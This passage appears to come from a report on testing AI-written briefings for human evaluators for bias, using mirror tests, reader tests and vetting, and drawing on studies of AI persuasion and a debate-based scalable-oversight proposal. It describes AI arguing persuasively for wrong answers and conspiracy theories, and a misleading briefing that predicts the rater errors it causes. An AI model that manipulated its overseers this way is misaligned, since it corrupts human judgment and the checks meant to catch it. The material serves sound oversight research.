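influence of the truth = T − W

Raters who always follow the briefing score 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second, and raters who always find the truth score the reverse. If T is 85% and W is 55%, the scores are 0.40 and 0.30, so the side a briefing takes affects verdicts more than the truth does. Raters who ignore the briefing score 0 on the first measure, and their second score reflects only what they worked out alone. Comparing the briefed raters' second score with an unaided group's shows whether raters learned anything from the briefings.

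Jones and colleagues used a similar design. They wrote 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and tried them on 90 students, who got 47% right on average. In the main experiments, they assigned advisers to argue for the right or the wrong answer. The table shows how often participants switched when the adviser disagreed with their first answer.

| Adviser and questions | Switched when the adviser was right | Switched when the adviser was wrong |
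|---|---|---|
| AI conversation, participants unsure | 76% | 82% |
| AI conversation, participants confident | 78% | 63% |
| Conversation with a person, participants confident | 65% | 33% |
| AI conversation, participants confident, no feedback | 81% | 48% |
| Bare hint naming an answer, participants confident, no feedback | 25% | 32% |

When participants were unsure, they followed the adviser whether it was right or wrong. When they were confident, they switched more often towards the truth. The difference was clear for human advisers but could be chance for the AI in the second row (p = 0.06). The large gap in the fourth row may partly reflect experience with the adviser, because each participant's AI was either always right or always wrong and the gap was small in the first conversation.

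The bare hints are a useful control. They contain no reasoning, so people have little basis for telling good hints from bad ones, and the small difference in the last row is in the wrong direction. Raters who know little about a subject may have much the same problem with a full briefing, because they can't tell a good argument from one that is merely fluent.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports mirror tests from four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI argued either for it or against it. In the first experiment, belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. A fact-checking model classified 91% of the theories as false, so on average the AI was about as persuasive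 for the wrong side as for the right one. Very large changes of mind, however, were more common when the AI argued against the theory.

In a later experiment, Costello and colleagues instructed the AI to use only accurate information. Arguments for the theories then raised belief by only 4.6 points, while arguments against them still lowered it by 11.0. The instruction worked mainly by removing falsehoods, which fell from 22.8% to 5.9% of the checkable claims supporting the theories. An organiser can use a mirror test in the same way to compare rules for briefing writers and keep the one that gives the truth the largest advantage.

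The two briefings need the same author, instructions, length and access to sources, but they don't need to be equally convincing. The right answer usually has better evidence behind it, and forcing the briefings to be equally convincing would remove the difference that raters need to notice.

When a briefing does not argue for either verdict, the organisers can write a false version of each true sentence, for example by changing the year a bridge opened from 1932 to 1934. The AI then briefs raters on both versions using its usual procedure. If raters accept the true and false versions about equally often, the AI is probably finding support for whatever it is asked to check.

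### The reader test

A simpler test is to have outsiders read the briefing and guess which verdict its author prefers. If the organisers removed an AI verdict but 90 of 100 outsiders can still guess it, the briefing reveals it.

Readers can guess the author's verdict from strong evidence as well as from slanted wording, so a correct guess doesn't prove that the briefing is slanted. Anyone who reads about a plaque dated 1932 will guess that the author rejects 1934. To isolate the wording, organisers can blank out the figures and findings, leaving phrases such as "only" and "an impressive". If the remaining text gives no hint of the verdict, about half the readers should guess each one. With 100 readers, a split between 40–60 and 60–40 could easily be chance. Alternatively, organisers can give two groups different wordings of the same evidence and compare their guesses.

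The mock-witness task, used to test the fairness of police lineups, provides a precedent. People who did not see the crime try to pick out the suspect, and in a fair lineup of six, each lineup member should attract about a sixth of the choices. In *Measuring lineup fairness from eyewitness identification data*, Menne, Winter and colleagues (2023) gave 753 mock witnesses lineups in which either every photograph except the suspect's was digitally altered or all six were unaltered. Their choices indicated that the lineups with altered photographs were less fair.

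But Menne and colleagues found no such bias among people who had watched a crime and received ordinary instructions. The bias appeared only when the instructions warned these witnesses that one photograph might stand out and discouraged them from rejecting the whole lineup. People looking for a clue can find one that others ignore, so outsiders may detect an opinion that would never affect a rater.

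Outsiders can also miss a bias that affects raters. Participants in Costello and colleagues' study rated the AI about equally unbiased whether it argued for or against a conspiracy theory, although both versions changed participants' beliefs.

When the United Kingdom's Electoral Commission tested questions for the referendum on leaving the European Union, it considered both whether the wording seemed biased and whether it affected votes. According to a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2013), some people would see positive or negative associations in the phrase "remain a member of the European Union", but the research found no evidence that the phrase changed how participants would vote. Two years later, the Commission judged the proposed question "not significantly leading" but still recommended changing it, because a perception of bias could make people doubt the result (WiredGov,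 *Electoral Commission recommends change to EU Referendum question*).

Organisers may have reason to change a briefing that only looks biased, particularly if a developer could use it to dispute the verdicts. But they should not approve a briefing merely because it looks fair, since they need experiments on raters' verdicts to determine whether it is.

### Vetting by advisers who disagree

Organisers can also ask people with opposed views to check a briefing before anyone uses it. This is standard practice in deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed to find out what the public would think if it knew more. A representative sample answers a survey, receives a briefing document, discusses the issues in moderated groups, questions experts with different views and then answers the survey again. The briefing document typically gives arguments for and against each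 proposal.

In answers published by the Stanford Woods Institute, the organisers of a climate policy poll say their materials are neutral because the vetting groups are balanced and participants rate the materials very highly. As with decision aids, such ratings are unlikely to reveal information that every adviser left out.

Gastil, Bacci and Dollinger (2010), in *Is Deliberation Neutral?*, looked for bias in how participants' opinions changed. They took 65 survey statements on which opinions had changed significantly, had coders rate the values each statement expressed, and checked whether opinions tended to move towards particular values. They found no general movement to the left or right (a correlation of 0.02). Opinions moved somewhat towards cosmopolitan views (0.21), and weaker movements towards egalitarian and collectivist views could have been due to chance.

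This is modest evidence of political neutrality. The sample was too small to rule out slight biases, and it left out every statement on which opinions had not changed significantly. The evidence also can't show whether the changes in opinion were warranted. If the facts favour international cooperation on some issue, well-informed people should become more cosmopolitan about it. Finally, Gastil and colleagues were testing the whole event, not just the briefing.

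One experiment did separate the effect of a briefing from the effect of discussion. In 2002, 133 people from the New Haven, Connecticut, area received balanced briefings on airport expansion and on sharing property tax revenue between towns. *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (2010) explains that half discussed the airport first and half discussed revenue sharing first. According to J-PAL's *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*, those who had discussed revenue sharing by the halfway point had changed their views dramatically, while those who had only received the briefing on it had not. The briefing alone therefore did not steer the group's average opinion. It may not have informed them much either, and some participants may never have read it.

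Critics of vetted materials mostly object to what the advisers were given to vet. One complaint, published on openDemocracy, is that the briefing for a Europe-wide poll combined five barely related areas of spending, including research, employment and energy, without giving separate figures. Even if advisers agree that a document is fair, it may lack facts that readers need.

A 2010 American event on the federal budget, which used methods similar to those of a deliberative poll, shows how a question can restrict the answers. *The Difference that Deliberation Makes* (Esterling, Fung and Lee, 2010) reports that 30 experts, from conservative to liberal, helped draft the background reading. The organisers then asked more than 3,000 participants to find ways to cut the projected 2025 deficit by $1.2 trillion. Participants could propose their own measures and could miss the target, but the workbook's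 42 options did not include accepting higher deficits. The think tank CEPR (2010) called the materials a "stacked deck" and objected that a billionaire campaigner against deficits was paying for most of the event. A commentator on the politics site Good Authority said that involving diverse organisations could have reduced bias, but thought it an open question whether it had.

None of these studies compares a vetted briefing with an unvetted one, so the case for vetting depends mainly on reasoning. An adviser who thinks a sentence is accurate will notice missing support, and one who thinks it is inaccurate will notice missing objections, but neither is likely to notice an assumption they share, such as the choice of a 100 g portion for strawberries. An organiser should therefore ask both advisers to approve the question and the available verdicts as well as the text, and should still test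 the briefing on raters after they approve it.

### Tasks without an answer key

The main experiment and the mirror test both require correct answers, but evaluators most need briefings on tasks where nobody knows them. Geoffrey Irving's May 2025 proposal, *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, assumes that people answer at most a small share ε (epsilon) of questions wrongly, but that nobody knows which ones.

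Irving applies this to a debate in which one AI, Alice, argues that a statement is true and another, Bob, tries to refute it. Bob may replace the human answers to any questions he chooses, up to the share ε. If Alice can still win, her case does not depend on people being right about any particular small set of questions. A case that depends on a single human judgment would fail because Bob would replace that judgment, but one with several independent lines of support might survive.

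Whether the assumption holds depends on which questions people are answering. Suppose they get 100 of 10,000 ordinary questions wrong, so the error rate ε is 1%. If the debaters learn to ask mostly about those 100, nearly every human answer in the debate could be wrong. Irving points out that developers can observe which questions trained debaters ask, but developers still have to assume how often people answer those questions correctly.

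In a comment on the proposal, Wei Dai objected that experiments can't verify ε when many of the questions have no correct answers to compare with people's. Irving replied that a team with more expertise and time can sometimes produce better answers, which gives a partial check on ordinary ones. Otherwise, developers can raise ε until the system stops making useful progress and then lower it slightly. Irving conceded that this second option "isn't amazing". It finds the most error that a useful system can tolerate, but people may make more errors than that. The first option is stronger, but it fails where even the best team can't establish the answer.

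Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, argued that human errors follow patterns that a single percentage can't describe. People make more mistakes when they are tired or rushed, and manipulation produces errors in a predictable direction. An AI that writes a misleading briefing may therefore be able to predict which errors it will cause. Testing the briefing first can expose some of these errors, so that an assumption like Irving's has fewer to cover.

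A briefing that passes on easy items may still fail on hard ones. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, participants followed true and false arguments about equally often on the questions they were least sure about. Organisers can check for this decline by sorting test items by difficulty, up to the hardest ones that experts can still settle. If c moves further from its best value as the items get harder, or the side a briefing takes affects verdicts more, organisers should expect worse results on items that experts can't settle. A steady result would be more encouraging, though it would not prove that the pattern continues on those items.

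A pass also applies only to the AI that wrote the tested briefings. In Jones and colleagues' last experiment, GPT-5 persuaded people more often than human advisers did (83% against 65%). Its success rate was 15 points higher when it argued for the truth than when it argued for a wrong answer, compared with 32 points for human advisers. That difference could be chance, but a more persuasive author may be better at making a wrong answer look right. Organisers should repeat the test whenever the model, its instructions or its training changes. They should also use new items each time and keep them out of the AI's training, so that it can't learn to write neutral briefings only for the sentences in the test.
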